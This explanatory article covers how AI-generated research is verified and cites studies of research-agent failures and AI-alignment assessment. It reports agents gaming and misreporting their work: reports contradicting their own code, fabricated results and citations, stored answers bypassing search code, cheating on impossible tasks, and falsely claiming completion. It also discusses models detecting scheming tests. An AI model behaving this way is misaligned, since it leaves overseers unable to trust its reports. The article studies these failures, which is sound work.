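# Verifying AI-generated research: how to catch unsound work and stalled lines of inquiry

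## What is AI research verification, and what can fail?

AI research verification means checking scientific and mathematical results produced by AI research agents. These agents are programs, today mostly built on large language models, that choose and carry out steps of a research project. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an agent if it selects its own next action within at least one stage of research, such as forming a hypothesis or running an experiment. A chatbot that answers single prompts while a person directs every step does not count. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects the agent's result, such as a program that tests proofs line by line, a repeat of the experiment or a human referee.

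Research by AI agents can go wrong in two ways even when the agents have no ill intent. The work can become unsound while still looking convincing, or the agents can do sound work but keep returning to approaches that are already popular. Deliberate sabotage by an AI with hidden aims is a separate problem.

### One research cycle

Suppose a research agent has a budget of computing time and a broad instruction to improve image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. It first chooses to study whether averaging a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) over the last stretch of training raises accuracy. A checker would have to establish that this question is still open and that an answer is worth the computing time. A literature search can find an earlier answer, but no comparable procedure exists for deciding whether the question is worth the computing time.

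Next, the agent designs an experiment to compare networks trained with averaging to networks trained without it. The checker has to establish that the results could count against the idea. If the agent spends a week tuning the averaged networks and leaves the ordinary ones on default settings, averaging will probably win even if it has no real benefit.

Then the agent writes the code and runs it. A check at this stage would have to show that the code does what the plan describes, that the runs took place, and that no test images are in the training data.

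In the analysis, averaging comes out half a percentage point ahead. Training the same network twice from different random starting points can produce a difference about that large, so the checker needs to know how much the results vary across repeated runs. The checker also needs to know how many other ideas the agent tried before this one. If an agent tests twenty worthless ideas independently, each at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

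When the agent writes the paper, each claim should follow from the results, the cited works should exist and support the sentences that cite them, and the failed runs should be reported. For example, a gain on one small image dataset does not show that weight averaging improves image classifiers in general.

The last stage is review, in which a human or machine referee accepts or rejects the paper. That verdict also needs checking, since a referee might reward fluent prose. One way to test this is to mix papers with known flaws into the submissions and count how many the referee accepts.

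Ding and colleagues name four defects that can go unnoticed in a finished manuscript: a weak baseline (the method a new one is compared against), a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, and a result picked afterwards from many attempts. These arise at different steps, and a check at one step can easily miss a defect from another. For example, an exact rerun of the lopsided comparison above would reproduce its result without showing that the comparison was unfair.

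### Soundness, novelty and importance

A piece of research is sound if its methods and evidence support what it claims. Whether anyone had shown the same thing before is a question of novelty, and whether the result changes what other people do or believe is a question of importance. Take a paper whose authors train a standard image classifier thirty times, publish every log, do the statistics correctly and conclude that accuracy falls when half of the training labels are wrong. The paper is sound. It is also neither new nor important, because researchers have long known this and nobody was waiting for confirmation. (Had the original finding been in doubt, the same careful repetition could have mattered a good deal.)

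Both failures concern bodies of research more than single papers. Drift is the build-up of unsound claims as later work relies on earlier errors. For example, one agent overstates the benefit of weight averaging, a later agent adopts averaging as its standard setting, and a third explains why averaging works. Even small error rates can do damage. If a conclusion depends on twenty earlier results, and each has an independent 98% chance of being sound, the probability that all twenty are sound is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three.

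Research stagnates when it stays within established approaches and misses better ones, even if the work is sound. A thousand correct papers on variants of weight averaging would be stagnation if a very different training method worked far better and nobody tried it.

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other. Rerunning every experiment would remove many unsound papers, but all thousand papers on averaging would pass. Strict checking might even make stagnation worse, because established approaches come with ready-made tests and reference results, while a new idea has neither and is harder to get accepted. Pushing agents towards unfamiliar approaches reduces crowding, but it also produces claims that have no baselines and that few experts can judge, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

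Philosophers of science described this tension long before research agents existed. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research that takes a shared framework for granted and works on the puzzles it supplies. Normal scientists do not set out to test the framework, and Kuhn thought that concentrating on puzzles in this way made detailed progress possible. A community begins to look for a new framework only when anomalies, results that resist explanation, accumulate.

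Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, evaluated whole research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions, which researchers protect from refutation by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and observations confirm some of them, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away known problems. His test works best in hindsight, because a degenerating programme can recover, and it sets no point at which a researcher should abandon one.

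Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, use the luminiferous aether to show how badly a whole field can judge its own direction. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through this medium. Bowkis and colleagues write that physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the Michelson-Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. This account is a little unfair, since physicists had good evidence that light was a wave and knew of no wave without a medium. But that makes the example more troubling, because much of the work within the aether programme was competent, and checking the calculations one by one would not have exposed the shared assumption.

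### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much a verifier can check depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. For fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, it is harder to specify what makes an answer good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

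Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Few people could write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but nearly everyone can tell whether a computer has got it right. Checking is harder for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment errs systematically. They count steering a body of research as one of these tasks. It involves deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, and stagnation is a failure to do this well.

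Research involves both kinds of task, sometimes within a single step. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent searches another model for bad behaviour. This task is less crisp than it looks. The agent either finds something or does not, but someone or something has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, and how to interpret and present what the model did. Any later judgment about the model's safety depends on all of those choices.

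An answer is easier to check than to produce when it comes with its own evidence and everyone agrees on what that evidence has to show. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a fully formal mathematical proof may take years to find, but a computer can check each step by fixed rules.

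Many empirical results can't be checked so easily. To confirm that one training method beats another, a checker may have to repeat the training, using about as much compute as the original. A claim that no better method exists can't be confirmed by a quick calculation such as multiplying factors together. Even when a program passes all its tests, it can fail on an input that nobody tested, so the tests may not establish that it works as claimed.

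When scientists can't check a result quickly, they have relied on later work to expose mistakes. Researchers build on a mistaken result, their next experiment goes wrong, and someone traces the problem back to that result. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify with confidence. Their focus is AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. They argue that waiting for mistakes to surface in alignment research could mean deploying a dangerous system before anyone finds them, and that errors in AI-written work may be especially hard to notice.

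### From robot scientists to language-model agents

The first machines to do research recorded their hypotheses and the origin of their data in machine-readable form, so an outsider could link each claim to the experiment behind it. Ding and colleagues trace these systems back to the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system that by 2004 could form hypotheses about yeast genetics, test them and interpret the results in a closed loop. Its successor Adam, described in 2009, was in their account the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. A later system, Eve, searched for new uses of existing drugs.

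Automated machine learning, or AutoML, developed with a similar discipline. Auto-WEKA (2013) searched for the best combination of a learning algorithm and its settings, and from 2017 neural architecture search did the same for the layout of neural networks. In both cases the program searched a space that people had defined and scored each candidate against an objective fixed in advance. This discipline also made the search narrow, since Auto-WEKA could only address questions its designers had already framed.

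Language models removed that limit. Around 2023, developers devised general techniques for turning a model into an agent. ReAct had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, Toolformer trained it to call outside software, and Reflexion had it criticise its own attempts and try again. From 2024, "AI scientist" systems combined these abilities in a single loop that generated an idea, wrote code, ran experiments and produced a manuscript. An automated reviewer or a workshop's referees then judged the manuscript.

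An agent's criticism of its own work is not an independent check. An early paper on ChemCrow, a language model equipped with chemistry tools, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator. Physical experiments help only to the extent that their measurements are reliable. The 2023 paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported dozens of newly synthesised inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether the products had been identified correctly.

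Some language-model systems kept a strict verifier. In FunSearch, which produced new mathematical results, a model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. Theorem-proving agents submit their proofs to a proof checker. These systems work where such a checker exists. Verification is weaker for open-ended systems. In the published systems that Ding and colleagues audited, released code was far more common than the records a reviewer would need to verify a result.

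### How much research AI does in late 2026

Most of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies that build the AI systems. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes public knowledge of automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". The company figures below are self-reported and concern research on AI itself, so they do not show how far automation has gone in biology or physics.

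OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time, so it does not show how much of the output was good.

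OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. The comparison covers only tasks for which the company could find a true outcome, so it favours tasks with clear-cut results. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. The company says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

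Anthropic published its own figures the same month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company rates tasks on another Epoch AI scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above in August 2026, and 26% at AL4, up from less than 1% at AL4 in February. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

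Those percentages depend on the kind of AI judgment that verification is supposed to test. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that an agent based on Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the 15,000 tasks behind the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method.

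METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a partly independent view on 5 November 2026, after spending about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that AI assistance accounted for much of the speed-up, but cautioned that the speed-up might be confined to tasks that a computer can grade and not extend to "messy" ones. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that catastrophic risk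 from them was low.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded this in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

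At Anthropic, people already struggle to check work as fast as agents produce it. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. That monitor looks for dangerous behaviour rather than checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion. The company still relied on human reviewers for code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that their work had become the bottleneck.

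## What mistakes do AI research agents make?

Much of what is known about these mistakes comes from researchers who followed agents through whole projects. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and judged results. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the manuscript. Three attempts failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

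The successful project had the easiest experiments, which needed only sampled answers and a calculation, whereas the other projects involved training complicated systems. The project tested whether semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning, could reveal attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. It could not, and the agents turned the project into an explanation of why. Well-trained models refuse such requests in nearly identical words, so their answers look consistent and therefore safe. People also helped choose the ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down the draft's claims, so the acceptance does not show that the agents could have written the paper alone.

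Trehan and Chopra saw six failures recur across the projects. The first was a tendency to default to whatever was common in the training data. The coding agent was told to search for the newest version of a software library, but it skipped the search and installed an old one. When something later broke, it often attributed the problem to the library and went back to the old version. Trehan and Chopra cite a similar complaint from the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found models overconfident in existing proof methods, perhaps because published mathematics rarely records why an obvious approach fails.

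The second failure was swapping a hard method for an easy one. One project needed a planner that searches through possible actions inside a learned simulation. Training hit time limits after 1% of its steps, so the agent rewrote the program around a simpler standard method, which it called more efficient. But the new program no longer contained the idea the project was meant to test.

The agents also lost track of their own decisions on long tasks. They made up training settings instead of reading the ones in the plan, and they called their own functions incorrectly. One draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation because the agent had stopped consulting the original idea.

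A fourth failure was declaring success too easily. In one case, the agent reported that it had validated its hypothesis when the measured error was exactly zero, which usually means something is broken. Trehan and Chopra suspect that models learn this habit from training that rewards them for being agreeable, but they did not test this.

The last two failures concern knowledge and judgment that experienced researchers take for granted. One agent chose a search depth of 50,000 for a job limited to six hours on a graphics processor, which was infeasible. Agents also drew conclusions from a single training run. In one project, they kept testing a hypothesis even though the baseline scored 95% below published results, so beating it would have meant little.

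### Reports that contradict their own files

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such failures are, which four projects in one field can't show. They turned 100 published papers from seven scientific fields into tasks, giving the agent the background and the open problem but withholding the paper's findings. In thirty tasks the agent had to improve a number, and the other seventy were open-ended. Eight combinations of a model and a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools, files and working loop) each attempted every task once. Experts read traces, the full records of what the agents did, and sorted the faults they saw into 45 patterns. An AI judge that could open the files and run the code then labelled all 800 runs.

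The judge recorded 12,712 faults, or about 16 per run. Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 7.9%. Mismatches between the report and the work were far more common. In 72.1% of runs, the code differed from the method the agent claimed to have used, and in 60.5% the report contained claims the judge could not trace to any code or log. Fei and colleagues note that the agent had usually produced both the claim and the file that contradicted it.

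Most often, in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but delivered the conclusion unchanged. For example, one agent compared a simple forecasting model for heating and cooling demand with a neural network, and reported that the simple model did 22.4% better. But the network had barely trained. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that such networks typically explain over 60%. In its review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable", yet it still opened the abstract with it instead of retraining the network, which would have been a small job.

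Some reports describe procedures that the agent's code does not contain, or give results for runs that the agent never carried out. The stronger models in this comparison seldom invented results. The judge found made-up results in only 3 of 100 runs with each of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36 of 100 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Other unsupported claims, such as conclusions that the method could not justify, were about equally common in all eight systems.

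These percentages are approximate. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the experts agreed with about 85% of the faults the judge flagged, and the judge missed about a fifth of the faults they found. Those runs were also used to refine the definitions, so agreement may be lower on new runs. Fei and colleagues do not report how reliable the judge was for each pattern, and they are less confident in the group of patterns that includes the 82.5% figure.

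Some of the labels also seem harsh. One agent studied how the adoption of digital tools differs between small firms of different sizes. The analysis counts this as choosing the wrong measure because the original paper reported a prediction error. But the agent received only the background and the open problem, so it may have had no way to know which measure the original paper used.

### Is the model or the scaffold at fault?

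Fei and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that the models are at fault. They base it on finding the same patterns in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, but no model ran in more than one scaffold, so there is no way to tell how much a model's mistakes would have changed in a different one. Six of the models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI.

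The common mistakes persisted when the model inside Claude Code changed. All six models could share a weakness, but Claude Code or the six-stage procedure that every agent followed could also have caused the mistakes. A better test would run the same model in several scaffolds, at least one of which forces the agent to act on its own review.

Fei and colleagues suggest a fix of this kind. Their set-up did not require the agent to change its report after a self-review. They say a system could refuse the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, though they have not tested this. They think other failures are harder to repair from outside the model. If an agent never considers a second hypothesis, for example, its files contain nothing that an automatic check could compare with the first.

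### Good engineering, rejected papers

An experiment with repeated outside criticism gives a partial answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for graphics processors. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. Since their own papers were not yet public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. (At least two agents in the study by Fei and colleagues found the source paper online.)

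The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to work around a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. But the reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

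The first question was about the "personas" of language models (the traits and characters they display) and how well people can control them. David Africa of the AI Security Institute called the agent's experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the results depended on decisions made after the fact. The traits looked hand-picked, and one measurement may have been circular. He also found the paper so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

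The second question was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have changed in character. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "proof by example". The failure of a few signals is weak evidence that the untried ones would fail too. Nguyen also found no original positive contribution, since earlier work had covered most of the same material.

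Both reviewers thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the reviewers' own first ideas. But after poor early results on small or artificial datasets, the agents rejected their most ambitious ideas and moved to safer ones. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent dropped all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never returned to the search, although it had about 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

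A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It even raised Nguyen's main objection, that failed tests of six statistics did not establish that the approach had no advantage. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, so giving an agent a review and asking for a revision is not enough. This somewhat supports the view that part of the problem lies in the models. It also shows a weakness in the rule that Fei and colleagues propose, since an agent could satisfy it by shrinking the claim until the paper is more honest but has little use.

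The agents also ignored instructions as the days went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the paid review service it had been told to use.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. On five occasions, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, but the main agent caught it each time before the final draft. This record is much better than the one Fei and colleagues report for overclaiming, even though both studies included Opus 4.8. That may be partly because Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work. They also asked a narrower question, whether the agents had deceived anyone, while Fei and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence.

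Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check that OpenClaw had not caused the failure. The new agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed, which was better than the artificial changes the first agent had mostly used. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, much of it trying out hypotheses, and again ran experiments too small to settle the question. The team changed both the model and the scaffold, so this run can't separate the two causes either, but it makes it less likely that the faults of one particular scaffold explain the failure.

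Two cases show that an agent can complete every technical step and still produce a paper that experts reject, but not how often this happens. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own approach to the same question, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. No human team attempted the same questions in six days. The set-up may also have encouraged weak negative results, because the agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing.

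Newer models seem better at engineering. The 2025 models that Trehan and Chopra used struggled with software libraries, while Opus 4.8 overcame every technical obstacle but one, though the two studies used very different tasks. There is less evidence that judgment has improved. Opus 4.8 had the fewest faults of the eight systems that Fei and colleagues tested, but it still averaged 14 per run, compared with 18 for the worst. Extended reasoning helped somewhat. When Kirgis and colleagues ran trials of Opus 4.8 without it, the literature reviews were poorer and the writing was much worse, but the basic failures were the same. They plan to test the newer Opus 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

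### Invented references

Fabricated citations are easier to count because a cited paper either exists or does not. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from the physical sciences, engineering and computing, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that their software classified 1,135 references in 619 papers as fabricated. The share of affected papers rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8%, so the software also flags some genuine references.

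*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a far larger number. Yin audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories and estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 alone point to works that do not exist. The difference in method probably explains part of the gap. Topaz's team checked only references with a digital object identifier, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article, so it would have missed invented references without one. Yin's repositories also hold many preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. In medicine, Topaz's team found fabricated references about twice as often in preprints as in peer-reviewed articles.

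Both audits cover papers that people submitted under their own names, so they don't measure the error rate of research agents. They also can't prove that a model invented any particular reference. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, Topaz's team listed deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake studies) as other possible sources. Yin gives stronger reasons to suspect AI. The number of fake references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and the problem is worst in papers whose style suggests AI-assisted writing.

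Models invent references when people ask for them directly. In a preprint from September 2026, Topaz's team reports that 26 language models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked to supply. Research agents can search the web, which should help, but Fei and colleagues still found invented or untraceable evidence in 13 of 100 runs with GLM-5.2, the best system on this measure, and in 61 with GPT-5 mini, the worst. In one run, an agent cited a Volkswagen web page as the primary source for a set of corporate sustainability ratings, though its log shows that it never opened the page.

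A real reference can also mislead. Hosseini, an expert who commented on the team's medical audit for Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, considers inaccurate or biased citations a bigger problem than invented ones, and says that researchers are far from being able to detect them. In 19% of runs, Fei and colleagues found real references that did not support the sentence citing them. For example, to support the claim that the composition of rock near the Earth's core weakens seismic waves, one agent cited work that attributes the weakening to temperature. A database search would have confirmed that the source exists, but only someone who read it would have noticed the problem.

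### Which mistakes would a routine check catch?

The mistakes in these studies differ in how much a checker needs to know about the field.

| Mistake | How a checker could find it | Knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Search for the title in databases | None |
| Experiment or number missing from the files | Compare the report with the code and logs | Little |
| Answer written into the program in advance | Trace which part of the code produced it | Little |
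| Known flaw left in the paper | Compare the agent's self-review with its abstract | Little |
| Real reference that does not support the claim | Read the source | Some |
| Baseline that barely works | Compare it with published results | Some |
| Sweeping conclusion from a few failed tests | Ask what else the agent should have tried | A great deal |
| Question or data too narrow to matter | Ask what other researchers would learn | A great deal |

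Even checks that need little expertise can miss a mistake if they examine the wrong thing. In a task on correcting errors in quantum computers, Fei and colleagues found a program that was supposed to search for the best arrangement. It contained real search code, but by default it skipped that code and returned a stored answer. Rerunning the program would not expose this, so a checker has to see which lines of code ran. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah describe four other pitfalls in AI-scientist systems that are hard to spot in the finished paper.

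*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction of a widely cited result in autonomous materials discovery. The correction removed one compound that had leaked from the training data and acknowledged that the "novel" compounds were new only to the prediction platform. Comparing two lists might have caught the leaked compound, but checking whether the others were new requires someone to know or search the chemical literature.

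Roughly a quarter of the faults that Fei and colleagues recorded are of kinds that routine checks could catch: engineering faults, code that differs from the stated method, untraceable claims, invented evidence and known flaws left uncorrected. The exact share depends on what counts as routine, and it does not reflect how serious each fault is. Most of the other faults involve questions such as whether an experiment tests its hypothesis, whether the comparison is fair, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

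In the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the AI reviews contained most of the human experts' main criticisms, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the research agents gave all the criticisms similar weight. One outside AI tool was more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited those recommendations in their final reports. Since both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

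## Why might such mistakes go unnoticed?

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the experts who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. Most referees know a submission's topic less well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research could contain serious errors that pass human review, and that these errors will be harder to find than the ones people make. They are writing about AI alignment research, where a missed error could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

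One argument considers a chain of AI systems in which each generation of research agents studies whether the next, more capable generation is safe. If the answer is good enough, that next generation joins the research. Each generation must produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The argument assumes that the first agents are not scheming, so nobody sabotages the research.

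The assessment could still be badly wrong. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far those results apply to the real system, and human judgment is unreliable on such questions. A single study can get this wrong. Even if every study is sound, people can reach a false conclusion by combining the results as if they were independent.

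### Training that rewards approval

Developers train models partly on human judgments of their answers. If the judges reliably recognise good work, the model learns to do good work. On tasks where the judges make systematic errors, training also rewards the mistakes they overlook.

Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. Reviewers used to find 50 errors and now find 9, so the agent seems to have improved by more than 80%. But the number of errors they miss has only fallen from 50 to 41.

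Training still does some good in this example, but Bowkis and colleagues also worry that it could make errors increasingly hard to spot, which might happen if a model learned to present weak work persuasively. They cite company tests in which models faced coding tasks that had no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present failure as success, but not that reviewers miss it, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and could easily recognise a false claim.

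In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and, less severely, Opus 4.6 skipped the trickier parts of large projects and then claimed to have finished. When he asked whether the model had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted right away that it had not. The write-ups sometimes fooled AI reviewers, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated tended to look better but accomplish less. His impression is that models are improving faster at making hard-to-check work look good than at doing it.

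This is one researcher's experience with unusually difficult, long-running tasks, and his explanation, poor grading during training, is a guess. He sees about a 70% chance that this behaviour will become much rarer within a year on tasks like his. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer, which are the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

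### Unfamiliar errors in large numbers

Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it can detect the test and may behave differently. Subtler clues might have the same effect, since models can sometimes identify a text's author from details that people don't notice.

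The file name is a hypothetical example, but researchers have recorded both humanlike mistakes and strange ones. A hurried student might also conclude from a few failed tests that an approach is hopeless. But few people would call their own finding uninterpretable and then open the abstract with it, as one agent did in the study by Fei and colleagues. Strange errors are also sometimes easy to see, such as a measured error of exactly zero, which should make any reviewer suspicious.

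Agents can also write papers faster than people can read them. Even if the error rate stayed the same, more errors would get through, and reviewers in a hurry might catch a smaller share. In support, Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 medical informatics review of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which shows that reviewers are under pressure but not how many more errors they miss because of it.

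A flaw in a metric could do more damage than a flaw in one paper. At present people design the metrics for alignment research and agents try to improve the scores, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design metrics too. If reviewers miss a flaw in an agent-designed metric, every later study that optimises for it inherits the flaw, which would be an especially fast form of drift.

They also predict that the safety of a system much smarter than people may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Such an argument might use concepts with no human equivalent, or rely on patterns that a model has picked up from vast amounts of data. Reviewers then couldn't tell whether it contained an error. This is the most speculative part of the case, and the paper gives no existing example.

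### Ten papers that share an assumption

Ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake because they have the same weights and learned from the same data. Ten people would bring somewhat different training and habits to a question, although people also have biases in common, and whole fields share methods and concepts. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

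They give no figures, but a constructed example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it. Each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. A "safe" report is therefore three times as likely when the model is safe, so each one divides the odds of danger by three. If the papers are independent and all ten report "safe", the odds that the model is unsafe fall from 1 to

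(0.3 / 0.9)¹⁰ = 1 / 59,049,

which is a risk of about 0.002%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is false. In that case every paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whatever the truth, so the reports carry no information and leave the odds at 1. Averaging over the two possibilities, the odds that the model is unsafe are

0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1,

which is a risk of 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the figure for independent papers.

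| Papers, all reporting "safe" | Risk if independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After about five papers, more papers of the same kind barely lower the risk. Ten "safe" reports in a row are more likely if the assumption is false, so they raise the probability that it is false from 10% to about 18%. If it is false, the model is still as likely to be unsafe as safe, so the risk is half of 18%, which is the 9% in the table.

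An extra paper that was just as accurate but did not depend on the assumption would help much more than another that did. It would cut the risk from 9.1% to 3.2%. Testing the assumption directly would also help. If researchers became 99% sure it was true, the risk after ten papers would be about 1%.

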